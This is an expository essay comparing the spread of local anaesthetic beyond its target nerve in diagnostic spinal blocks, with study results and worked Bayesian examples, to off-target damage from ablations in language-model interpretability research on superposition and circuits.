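The evidence from patients for using the smaller volume is weaker. In *Randomized Study Assessing the Accuracy of Cervical Facet Joint Nerve (Medial Branch) Blocks* (2010), Cohen, Strassels and colleagues gave 24 people medial branch blocks in the neck, using either 0.5 ml or 0.25 ml of bupivacaine mixed with contrast. CT scans showed 16 instances of stray spread in nine patients at the larger volume and 7 in six patients at the smaller, but chance could have produced this difference (P = 0.07). More than half of the stray spread came from injections at C3, the third vertebra of the neck, that also surrounded the third occipital nerve.

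These results seem to conflict with the early neck X-rays, which showed no spread to diagnostically important nerves after a full millilitre of fluid. The imaging method may explain part of the difference. An X-ray flattens the neck into a single picture, whereas CT shows it in slices and can reveal a thin layer of contrast beside a nerve. The two groups of researchers also checked different neighbouring nerves for spread.

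The cadaver study by Tran and colleagues most strongly challenges the claim that the block is selective. They made 20 injections in two lightly embalmed bodies, one at each medial branch from L1 to L5 on both sides, and discarded one because they forgot the dye. In 18 of the remaining 19, the dye had stained the medial branch and also the lateral and intermediate branches of the dorsal ramus. Earlier anatomical work had not counted the lateral and intermediate branches. In 16 of the 19, fluid had also run forward through the foramen, and in 12 of those it had reached the side of the vertebral body, near the sympathetic chain, a series of nerve clusters along the spine. Nerves near this chain carry signals from the discs.

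In Tran's study, each injection of 0.25 ml of dye followed 0.25 ml of contrast, so the tissue received 0.5 ml, the same as the larger dose in the 2018 experiment. The two cadaver studies are therefore compatible. Tran's procedure is also realistic, because a physician who injects contrast and then anaesthetic adds the two volumes together in the same way.

Two bodies are a very small sample, even with many injections in each. All ten injections in one reached the side of the vertebral body, but only two did in the other. This spread, the study's most dramatic finding, may therefore reflect one unusual spine or a slightly different way of placing the needle in it. The staining of the lateral and intermediate branches is a more reliable finding, because it occurred almost every time in both bodies.

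Forward spread was also far more common in the cadavers (84 per cent) than in Dreyfuss's volunteers (16 per cent), after the same total volume. Tran and colleagues accept that dead tissue may exaggerate spread, although they cite microscopic studies in which lightly embalmed tissue resembled living tissue. They also list needle placement as a possible cause. The true rate for the lateral branches will remain unknown until someone repeats the injections in living people and examines those branches.

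### From a stained nerve to a wrong diagnosis

The staining figures probably overstate how many nerves a block numbs. Dye shows that fluid reached a nerve, but the thin film at the edge of an injection may not contain enough drug to numb it. In one small retrospective series, none of the patients whose contrast ran from the sacroiliac joint to the S1 opening reported the numbness or weakness of an S1 block.

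A better test is to look for the wrong diagnoses that spread should cause. If anaesthetic often spreads forward and numbs discs or nerve roots, patients with disc or root pain should have more false-positive medial branch blocks than other patients. Cohen, Larkin and colleagues examined this in 2004 in *The causes of false-positive medial branch (facet joint) blocks in soldiers and retirees*, using 0.5 ml blocks. Tran and colleagues report that false positives were no more common in patients with disc or root pain, and were more common in patients without disc pain.

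This is good evidence against the most obvious explanation, that anaesthetic leaks into the foramen and masks pain from a disc. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers identified disc pain by disc stimulation, a test of uncertain validity. Mislabelling patients could have hidden a real difference between the groups, though it is less likely to have reversed one.

Tran and colleagues suggest that the anaesthetic may also reach small sensory nerves in the foramen, the sympathetic chain and especially the lateral branches, which feed the cluneal nerves. By some estimates, the prevalence of pain is as high as 14 per cent for the superior cluneal nerves and 13 per cent for the middle cluneal nerves. Nobody has shown how many of these patients have a positive medial branch block because the anaesthetic spread.

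Spread does the most harm when the treatment reaches less tissue than the test did. Wahezi, Silva and colleagues report that the heat lesion in radiofrequency denervation is only 5 to 7 mm across, whereas their dye covered 2 to 3 cm. A block can therefore correctly show that numbing an area stops the headache, yet lead physicians to choose a treatment that misses the responsible nerve. They advise physicians to consider treating both occipital nerves after a positive block of the third. This would solve the practical problem, but it could destroy a nerve that isn't causing the headache.

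### Nerve roots and the root one level down

With a selective nerve root block, it is easier to predict which neighbouring nerve the anaesthetic might reach. The L4 nerve leaves the spine through the foramen, an opening between the L4 and L5 vertebrae. At that height the L5 root is still inside the spinal canal, slightly closer to the midline, on its way down to its exit. Anaesthetic injected around the L4 nerve can flow inward through the foramen and reach the L5 root.

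*Spread of Contrast During L4 and L5 Nerve Root Infiltration*, a retrospective analysis of X-rays and medical records, measured how often contrast reached neighbouring roots. With 1 ml of contrast, an injection at L4 reached the L5 root in 46.1 per cent of patients, and an injection at L5 reached the S1 root in 57.7 per cent. Fluid reached the passing root of the same segment and the roots of the segment above at significantly different rates (p < 0.0001). The researchers concluded that blocks given one after the other could tell L4 from L5 pain, which makes sense only if the fluid reached the passing root more often.

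Halving the volume seems to greatly reduce spread to neighbouring roots. Wolff, Groen and Wilder-Smith (2006), in *Influence of Needle Position on Lumbar Segmental Nerve Root Block Selectivity*, gave 65 patients 0.5 ml of lidocaine mixed with contrast at L4, L5 or S1. X-rays showed local epidural spread in 47 per cent of L4 blocks and 28 per cent of L5 blocks, but the fluid reached a neighbouring root in only three patients (5 per cent). It entered the epidural space more often when the needle tip was closer to the midline, though this association was not quite statistically significant (P = .06).

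The 1 ml and 0.5 ml results come from two studies with different patients and different ways of reading the images, so the tenfold drop may not be due to volume alone. A small experiment in the neck supports the same conclusion more directly. In *Distribution patterns of transforaminal injections in the cervical spine*, Anderberg, Säveland and Annertz (2006) injected 0.6, 1.1 or 1.7 ml at nerve roots in the neck, with three patients per volume, and mapped the fluid with CT. They considered only the 0.6 ml injections selective enough for diagnosis. Spread also depended on the size of the foramen, which a physician can't change.

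Irwin, Khan and Sanderson point out in *The role of needle tip position* that root blocks can be particularly difficult in patients with spinal deformity, and that the position of the needle tip is crucial for keeping the injected fluid off the passing root.

### False positives traced to overflow

The studies above measured where fluid went. In *Value of diagnostic lumbar selective nerve root block*, Yeom and colleagues (2008) also recorded how patients' pain changed. They chose patients whose leg pain had been traced to a single nerve root, so they knew which root was causing the pain before injecting. They recruited 83 patients and analysed 47, none of whom had had back surgery. Each received a block at the painful root and one or two control blocks at neighbouring roots.

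As Beynon and colleagues describe, the patients rated their pain 30 minutes after each injection of 1 ml of 2 per cent lidocaine. With the threshold at 70 per cent relief, the results were:

| Site of the block | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Painful root | 27 | 20 |
| Neighbouring root | 8 | 50 |

Specificity was 86 per cent, but sensitivity was only 57 per cent. Of the 35 positive results, 27 (77 per cent) were right, as were 50 of the 70 negative results (71 per cent). Overall, 73 per cent of the blocks gave a correct result, which Yeom and colleagues call only moderate accuracy.

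They then re-examined the X-rays to find out why the other results were wrong. They concluded that the false positives occurred because fluid had overflowed from the healthy root into the epidural space or onto the painful root. The false negatives had other causes, including too little fluid around the nerve.

This is the most direct evidence that spread produces wrong diagnoses, because the same patients had both the stray fluid and the misleading relief. But overflow convincingly explains the false positives only if it was less common in the 50 controls that gave no relief, and at 1 ml it may well have been common there too. It is also surprising that overflow would explain all of them, leaving none due to patients' expectation of relief, although the demanding threshold of 70 per cent relief would have excluded some of that kind.

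The 86 per cent may be too high, as Beynon and colleagues note, because the control roots looked healthy from the start. In practice, physicians use the block when several roots look suspicious, and a worn but painless neighbour may not behave like a healthy one. Yeom's group also chose the 70 per cent threshold after comparing thresholds in these same patients, and a threshold chosen this way tends to perform slightly worse in new patients.

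### What spread does to one positive result

Suppose a patient's leg pain comes from either the L4 or the L5 root, and the scan and examination make the two equally likely. The physician blocks L4. For simplicity, this example uses invented chances of relief: 90 per cent if the anaesthetic reaches the painful root and 10 per cent if it doesn't.

If the anaesthetic never leaves L4, the probability that L4 is the source after a positive block is

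$$P(\text{L4} \mid \text{relief}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90$$

Now suppose that the anaesthetic also reaches L5 in 46.1 per cent of L4 blocks, as the contrast did in the X-ray series. A patient whose pain comes from L5 then has two ways to feel relief. The fluid may reach L5 and numb it, or the patient may report relief anyway:

$$P(\text{relief} \mid \text{L5}) = 0.461 \times 0.9 + 0.539 \times 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

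The chance of relief when L4 is the source is still 0.9, so

$$P(\text{L4} \mid \text{relief}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.47} \approx 0.66$$

The patient's relief is the same in both calculations, but spread raises the chance that a surgeon who operates on L4 is at the wrong level from one in ten to one in three. The table gives the result for other rates of spread.

| Share of L4 blocks that also reach L5 | Probability that L4 is the source after relief |
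|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 46.1 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

The 5 per cent row uses the rate at which 0.5 ml reached any neighbouring root in the 2006 study, and shows how much diagnostic value a smaller injection could recover. In the last row, the block always numbs both roots, so it can't help to choose between them.

Spread weakens a negative result much less than a positive one. If a patient feels no relief from the L4 block, the chance that L4 is the source is 10 per cent with no spread and about 16 per cent with 46.1 per cent spread. Anaesthetic that spreads can relieve pain from a neighbouring nerve, but it doesn't make the block more likely to fail when L4 is the source.

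Yeom's results suggest that the real damage at 1 ml may be smaller than in the example. If the two roots start out equally likely, the sensitivity of 57 per cent and specificity of 86 per cent give

$$\frac{27/47}{27/47 + 8/58} \approx 0.81$$

after a positive block. Some of the fluid that reaches a neighbour may be too little to numb it. Direction may matter as well. If fluid mostly reaches the root below, a control block above the painful root could easily produce a false positive, while one below it rarely would. An average over both kinds of control would then hide the greater risk for the blocks above.

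### Watching the fluid with contrast medium

The example used an average rate of spread because the physician injected blind. Contrast medium shows where the fluid went in this particular patient. If it stayed at L4, relief makes L4 90 per cent likely to be the source of the pain. If it also reached L5, relief means only that one of the two roots is painful, and the probability that it is L4 stays at 50 per cent. The 66 per cent figure is a weighted average of these two probabilities.

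Under the same assumptions, images would show spread to L5 in about 61 per cent of the positive blocks. A physician who took the images seriously would therefore have to treat most positive blocks as inconclusive.

The pictures seem to show accurately where the fluid went. Tran and colleagues X-rayed the contrast, then dissected the same tissue and found the dye where the contrast had been. But a picture can't show whether the drug was strong enough to numb what it touched, so a physician who sees spread knows only that a second explanation is possible.

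Researchers disagree about when to inject the contrast. Dreyfuss and colleagues say that it must go in before the anaesthetic, mainly to detect uptake into a vein. This also lets a physician who sees the fluid heading for the foramen move the needle before injecting any drug. But the anaesthetic then adds to the volume, so it may spread further than the contrast did on the image. *Influence of needle tip position on injectate spread* recommends mixing contrast into the medication, which shows the full extent of the flow. By then, however, the drug is already in the tissue, and the physician can only allow for any unwanted spread when interpreting the result. A physician could do both by testing with a small amount of contrast and then mixing more into the anaesthetic, provided that the total volume stays small.

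### Injecting less

Injecting less anaesthetic prevents spread. Van Oosterwyck and colleagues report that international guidelines recommend 0.25 to 0.5 ml for each medial branch. For a diagnostic root block, the review *Spinal Injections* recommends 0.5 ml of anaesthetic without steroid. The cadaver results support using the lower end of the range for the medial branch, and any contrast injected beforehand should count towards the limit.

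In the randomised study of the neck by Cohen, Strassels and colleagues, physicians missed the target nerve no more often with the smaller injection. They missed six nerves out of 86, three at each volume. That is too few misses to rule out a modest difference, but there was no sign that halving the dose makes the block unreliable.

The trade-off over volume may be harder to manage at a nerve root. Yeom's blocks failed to relieve 20 of 47 patients at the painful root even with 1 ml, and one reason was too little fluid around the nerve. The study also had errors from fluid that spread too far. Careful needle placement can reduce both kinds of error, but changing the volume may reduce one and increase the other.

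### Testing the skin

The physician can check which nerves the drug silenced by testing for numbness, which gives information that contrast can't. Each spinal nerve serves a strip of skin called a dermatome. After an L4 block, the physician can prick the skin of the leg and ask the patient where the prick feels dull. If the L4 dermatome feels normal, the block may have failed. If both the L4 and L5 dermatomes are numb, the drug may have spread.

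In real patients, the numb area often doesn't match the dermatome map. Wolff, Groen and Crul (2001), in *Diagnostic lumbosacral segmental nerve blocks with local anesthetics*, performed 40 root blocks in 29 patients, each with 0.5 ml of lidocaine and 0.25 ml of contrast. On a standard dermatome map, the numb area covered 2.7 dermatomes on average, with a range from none to six. The numb area included the injected nerve's dermatome in only 80 per cent of cases. On a second map that allowed neighbouring dermatomes to overlap, that figure rose to 88 per cent, but the average numb area also grew, to 3.6 dermatomes.

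Single nerves probably serve wider and more variable areas of skin than the map suggests, so 2.7 numb dermatomes need not mean that the typical block silenced two or three roots. In the 2006 study, also led by Wolff, X-rays showed 0.5 ml reaching a neighbouring root in only 5 per cent of patients. X-rays may miss some spread, and the 2001 injections were slightly larger, but these differences seem too small to explain the 2.7 figure. Numbness in the L5 area is therefore weak evidence that the drug reached the L5 root.

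Before each block, Wolff and colleagues also passed a small current through the needle and asked where the patient felt tingling. This identifies the nerve at the needle tip before any drug can spread. On the map with overlap, the tingling fell in the expected dermatome in 98 per cent of cases. That makes it a better guide to the needle's position than the later numbness, but it can't show where the drug goes afterwards.

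The medial branch serves no known patch of skin, so testing for numbness could only detect spread to other nerves. New numbness in the buttock after a medial branch block would suggest that the drug had spread to the lateral branches. Normal feeling would be less informative, because several spinal levels contribute to the cluneal nerves and the others could preserve sensation. Tran and colleagues propose comparing contrast flow with loss of sensation in future work, which would show whether this check is useful.

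### Blocking the neighbour separately

When spread can't be excluded, the physician can block the neighbouring nerve on another day and compare the results. This comparison is useful because the fluid tends to spread downward, so an injection at L4 often reaches L5, but one at L5 should seldom reach L4.

In the example, a positive L4 block with 46.1 per cent spread left L4 66 per cent likely to be the source of the pain. If an L5 block never reaches L4 and has the same 90 and 10 per cent chances of relief, its failure to relieve the pain raises the probability of L4 to about 95 per cent. Relief lowers that probability to about 18 per cent, making L5 the likely source despite the positive L4 block.

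The calculation also suggests that it is generally best to block the lowest suspected root first. If a physician starts with L5, one injection gives a clear answer, because relief makes L5 90 per cent likely and no relief makes L4 90 per cent likely. If S1 is also suspected, the physician should start there, since an L5 block can reach S1.

These figures assume that chance affects the two blocks independently. A patient who reports relief mainly because they expect it may do so both times, and a second injection would then add less information than the arithmetic suggests. (Repeating the block at the same nerve is a separate control, with its own difficulties.)

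Anaesthetic injected at the medial branch has no such safe direction to spread, because the lateral branch leaves the same dorsal ramus nearby. The physician can instead numb the cluneal nerves farther out, at the buttock, where the anaesthetic is unlikely to reach the facet joint's supply. Tran and colleagues suggest this block for patients whose pain persists after denervation despite a positive medial branch block. Doing the cluneal block before denervation would be more useful to the patient. If it stops the pain on its own, the earlier relief is no longer clear evidence that the pain comes from the facet joint, and the physician has a reason to leave the medial branch intact.

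## What resembles spread in a network, and how to measure it

Anaesthetic can spread to nearby nerves, but ablating one attention head doesn't change the head beside it, because heads in the same layer don't take each other's outputs as input.

An ablation can remove more than the function the researcher meant to remove. The chosen part may be larger than the function, it may serve several functions, or the network may represent two things along overlapping directions. Any of these can cause the mistake that spread causes in the clinic. A behaviour fails, and the researcher blames the loss of the suspected function when the cause was the loss of something else removed with it.

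### Downstream effects are not spread

Every ablation also changes values further along in the network. In the Colosseum example, ablating the MLP layer that retrieves "Rome" leaves a later head with nothing to copy, so that head's output changes even though the ablation didn't alter the head itself. Such downstream changes are an expected effect of ablation rather than spread, just as physicians expect a successful nerve block to quiet neurons in the spinal cord and don't call that spread.

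When an ablation also changes a second behaviour, that change is a consequence of losing the named function if it would still have happened with only that function removed and everything else the part does left intact. Otherwise, the ablation took away something extra. Researchers often can't test this because they have no way to remove the function on its own.

*Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports an effect that could be spread, though it comes from amplifying neurons rather than ablating them. Multiplying the activity of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Changing the poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic. The paper attributes this difference to depth, since every layer after the eighth receives the altered signal, whereas the arithmetic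 is already finished by layer 21. But the experiment can't rule out that the layer 8 neurons also help with poetry directly.

Depth therefore matters when comparing two ablations. A late ablation can affect only the little computation that remains, so it may leave other tasks intact even if the ablated part has several functions.

### Parts larger than the function

Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 9,216 neurons in each MLP layer. Ablating a layer switches off all of them, even though the behaviour under study may depend on only a few.

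Early work on where language models store facts used even larger targets. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a factual prompt and added noise to the words naming the subject, so that it no longer produced the correct answer. They then restored the original activations in selected places to see which ones recovered the answer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they tested the MLPs by restoring ten consecutive layers at a time.

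Restoring a window of layers can identify the right region of the network, but not the right layer. Suppose the whole effect comes from layer 17. Ten overlapping windows contain that layer, so all ten restore the answer, and a plot of the results shows a broad hump. Ten layers that each contributed a tenth of the effect could produce a similar hump.

Ablating a smaller target helps in such cases. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports an experiment on the neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish "bank" as a financial institution from "bank" as the side of a river. Ablating the neurons selective for the financial sense made the model worse at predicting sentences about finance but did not change its performance on sentences about rivers. Over a larger set of words, ablating sense-selective neurons lowered the model's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 percentage points, from an average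 of 73 per cent, while ablating other neurons lowered it by less than one point.

According to the same work, two sentences that share a word activate many of the same neurons, even when the word means different things in each. An ablation is therefore needed to tell whether those neurons do the same job in both sentences, because measuring overlap doesn't show this.

### Parts with several functions

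Ablating a smaller part no longer isolates one function when several functions share the same numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Ablating this one to test its role with city names would also remove whatever it contributes to date formats.

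The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in small artificial networks in 2022. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a city". In this account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network can store more features than that if it tolerates some interference between them.

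For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation extends in that feature's direction. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. If the network ignores negative readings, there is no error. When two features are active together, each with strength 1, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and two are seldom active together.

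Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, but training does not have to align features with the axes. A single neuron can therefore partly represent many features.

### The cost of overlapping directions

A researcher can remove any chosen direction from the activation instead of ablating a neuron. The damage to a feature along another direction depends only on the angle between the two directions.

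Suppose that one component writes a feature by adding $s\,b$ to the activation. Here $b$ is a vector of length 1 and $s$ is the feature's strength. A later component reads the feature by taking the dot product with $b$, which gives back $s$ because $b \cdot b = 1$. The researcher now removes another direction $a$, also of length 1, from the activation $x$:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot a)\,a$$

This turns the feature's contribution from $s\,b$ into

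$$s\,b - s\,(b \cdot a)\,a$$

The later component still reads along $b$, so it now gets

$$s - s\,(b \cdot a)^2 = s\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$. The feature has lost a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of its signal, although the researcher never aimed at it.

With $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the dot product is 0.6 and the loss is 36 per cent. Removing the component along $a$ turns $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(0, 0.8)$, whose dot product with $b$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Since $a$ is the first neuron's axis, ablating that neuron has the same effect on the feature.

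| Angle between the directions | Signal lost |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0 per cent |
| 80° | 3 per cent |
| 60° | 25 per cent |
| 45° | 50 per cent |
| 30° | 75 per cent |

If the researcher removes several mutually perpendicular directions, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each. Ablating a component's whole output removes every direction in it, so every feature it writes loses the component's entire contribution.

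A researcher who knows $b$ could protect it by removing only the part of $a$ that is perpendicular to $b$. In the example, this spares $b$ completely but leaves 36 per cent of the signal along $a$. Subtracting exactly what the target feature contributed would avoid this compromise, but requires knowing that feature's strength. With two features in two dimensions, simple algebra gives the strengths. With more features than dimensions, the researcher can't work them out without an extra assumption, usually that only a few features are active at once.

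Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption. They are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, studied how interventions on one dictionary feature affect the others. Pushing a feature by an amount $\delta$ changes the reading of another by $\delta\cos\theta$. Miller and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting error in the model's output. The part of the limit due to the intervention grows with

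$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (f_k \cdot f_j)^2$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of the feature they push and the sum runs over all the others. The squares appear because they measured squared error. In the ablation formula, the cosine enters twice for a different reason: once when the removal takes part of the feature, and again when the later component reads what is left.

Some overlap between features is unavoidable, but very little. Their dictionary had 65,536 features for the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound, a mathematical result, sets the minimum overlap for that many directions. With these numbers, removing one feature must take away at least about 0.04 per cent of the others' signal on average. Features in real dictionaries overlap more than this, as Miller and colleagues found when they trained a dictionary without any pressure to keep its features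 apart. They also cite evidence that features with unrelated meanings are almost perpendicular. If so, removing a feature should mostly damage related features, just as stray anaesthetic mostly reaches nearby nerves.

To reduce the overlap, they penalised it while training the dictionary and then retrained the model to work with the result. They then found 12 features for men's first names and swapped one for another in a total of 3,960 trials on school mathematics problems. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one. The model's mathematical accuracy stayed about the same, but this is weak evidence that the swap affected nothing else, because changing someone's name shouldn't change the arithmetic. Direct measures of interference improved only slightly, and only at the strongest penalty. The method also changes the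 model, so it can't help a researcher learn how an existing model works.

### A table of tasks and ablations

A researcher who doesn't know which functions share a part can still measure what else an ablation damages. They find a circuit for each of several tasks, ablate one circuit at a time, and test all the tasks after each ablation. The figures in this example are invented and show how many percentage points each ablation lowers accuracy.

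| Circuit ablated | Addition | Name completion | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Name completion | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Science questions | 20 | 10 | 55 |

A row shows how far one ablation reaches. A column shows how vulnerable one task is to different ablations. The specificity gap uses the columns: it is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average damage from ablating the others. For addition, this is

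$$60 - \frac{10 + 20}{2} = 45$$

That result makes the addition circuit look more dedicated than it is. Ablating it also lowers scores on the other tasks by 40 and 45 points (first row), so the circuit evidently does much more than addition. Along the row, the difference is only 17.5 points. A researcher who wants to know whether an ablation was selective should therefore read along the rows. Averaged over all the tasks, the two calculations always give the same answer, here 33.3 points, so the choice between them matters only for individual circuits.

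Differences in difficulty can distort the table. If a model scores 57 per cent on a true-or-false task, where guessing scores 50, ablation should lower its score by no more than about seven points. Ratios can also mislead when the effects are small. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), ablating two directions linked to moral judgments had selective effects close to zero, so the selectivity ratios below 1 are little evidence that the ablation was poorly targeted.

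### Circuits that serve nearly every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, filled in such a table for six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

They built circuits from two kinds of unit, components (234 to 1,188 per model) and single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much patching each unit would change the answer and kept the top 10 per cent of units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated this with two estimation methods, EAP-IG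 and RelP, to check that the results didn't depend on how they ranked the units.

| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Median reuse across examples, EAP-IG | 88.6 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Median reuse across examples, RelP | 78.4 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

Reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. By this measure, the component circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more selective, but contained only a small part of what the model used on any given example. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

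The size of the component circuits explains much of their poor selectivity. With EAP-IG, the average example's circuit contained more than half of the model's MLP layers for every task in all five models. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, it contained nearly 24 of the 26. Ablating any task's circuit in that model removes most of its MLP layers, so performance on the other tasks is expected to fall. The neuron circuits were far smaller relative to the model, at about 1 per cent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, so the two kinds of circuit differ in how much is removed as well as in the kind of unit. Enlarging the circuits by selecting the top 30 per cent instead of the top 10 also reduced the neurons' advantage, lowering their gaps to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

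The results also depend on the estimation method. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (1 means identical, 0 means nothing in common), while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The 5.4-point gap for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps close to zero.

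Several tasks didn't fit the pattern. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition didn't share with the task it was paired with, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent, so some components seem to be largely dedicated to addition. The true-or-false circuits mattered little at either level, perhaps because some models were barely better than guessing before ablation. The two sets of science questions had overlapping neuron circuits, unlike almost every other pair. The neuron gap for science questions is therefore an underestimate, because one of the five "other" circuits is nearly the same as the task's own.

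Name completion was the strangest exception, because ablating its neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy at all. A follow-up with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that name-completion examples shared left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own most important features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

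Overall, the features behaved much like neurons. Their specificity gap averaged 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy, against 29.7 per cent for neurons and −0.2 per cent for components. Features were somewhat more consistent across examples (17.3 per cent reuse, against 9.4 per cent for neurons), and a feature circuit needed only about a tenth as many units as a neuron circuit. But neither kind of circuit was fully selective. On the four tasks where these ablations had an effect, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 26 to 31 per cent of its original value.

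### Neurons for one kind of reasoning

Results are more encouraging in larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the division of labour between networks in the human brain. For each task, they found the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. While the model did a different task, they replaced those neurons' activations with values from a version of the second task's prompt that had a different correct answer.

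Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 per cent when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall on other tasks in the domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 per cent | 4.1 per cent |
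| Social reasoning | 7.9 per cent | 2.0 per cent |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

The choice of replacement values could have hidden some damage because, as Khemais showed, patching can't detect a contribution that is the same on both prompts. But Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model using zeros as the replacement values, which would expose such contributions. Tasks in other domains lost less than 1 per cent, so hidden sharing of this kind seems to be small.

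These results agree with Li and Subramani's more than the two titles suggest. Both groups found that ablating neurons can be fairly selective, and Han and colleagues didn't test whole components. The overlap figures are also similar. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Han and colleagues found an overlap of 0.129 between the top neurons for tasks in one domain, against 0.030 for tasks in different domains. They consider 0.129 substantial because it is about four times the figure across domains. Li and Subramani describe anything up to 0.19 as barely overlapping because they compare it with the overlap for components.

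Whether these neurons are selective also depends on the function the researcher names. Ablating them damages logic and code as well as addition. That effect is too broad if the claim is that they perform addition, but it is evidence for the claim that they support formal reasoning.

One reply to worries about shared circuits is that the reuse may be real structure. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour it, because a model that can apply one operation in many settings should generalise better. They cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that a name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks use the same algorithm.

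Two tasks may also share a part simply because the model needs it for everything. Of the 17 components that belonged to all six task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task, while the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task. Ablating a shared part and testing the model on unrelated tasks can distinguish a general need from a shared algorithm. A shared algorithm is plausible if performance drops only on tasks that seem to need the same operation, but if it drops on every task, the part probably does more general work.

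When two tasks really do reuse the same part, ablating it correctly shows that both depend on it. Normal anatomy is then a better clinical comparison than spread, because numbing one medial branch affects both of the facet joints it serves even when the anesthetic doesn't spread.

### Why a smaller target may not help

Injecting less works against spread because the neighbouring nerve is a separate structure some distance away. In networks, ablating fewer neurons can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues varied the number in one model, Qwen2.5-32B:

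| Share of neurons ablated | Fall within the domain | Fall in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 15.0 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 12.9 |
| 0.1 per cent | 18.3 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 9.0 |
| 1 per cent | 29.0 per cent | 6.2 per cent | 4.7 |
| 5 per cent | 43.0 per cent | 16.6 per cent | 2.6 |

The smallest ablation was the most selective, presumably because the neurons with the strongest effect on a task are also the most specialised. Each larger ablation added neurons with more general functions.

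But this only helps when different functions use different neurons. A polysemantic neuron produces one number that contributes to several features, and there is no smaller part of it to ablate. The researcher can ablate directions instead, which may match the features better, but those overlap too. If two features are 60 degrees apart, removing one also removes 25 per cent of the other's signal, however precisely the researcher has identified the direction. Half-removing it would reduce the damage to the other feature but leave half of the target in place.

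Smaller units also make it harder to describe the whole mechanism. In Li and Subramani's experiments, moving from components to neurons raised selectivity but sharply reduced reuse across examples. A researcher who ablates only the neurons common to most examples may miss those that produce the behavior in a particular example, as happened with name completion. A clinician who injects too little can also miss the nerve, but the nerve is in roughly the same place for every injection in that patient.

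If the excess damage occurred because the target was too large, the researcher should try smaller parts. If it occurred because the functions share the same numbers, it is usually more useful to measure the damage and describe the part as serving all of them.

### Looking for unexpected symptoms

A table of task scores can only show damage that affects the tasks in it. It also can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to add from one that can no longer write a sentence, since both score zero on addition. To tell them apart, researchers have to read what the models write.

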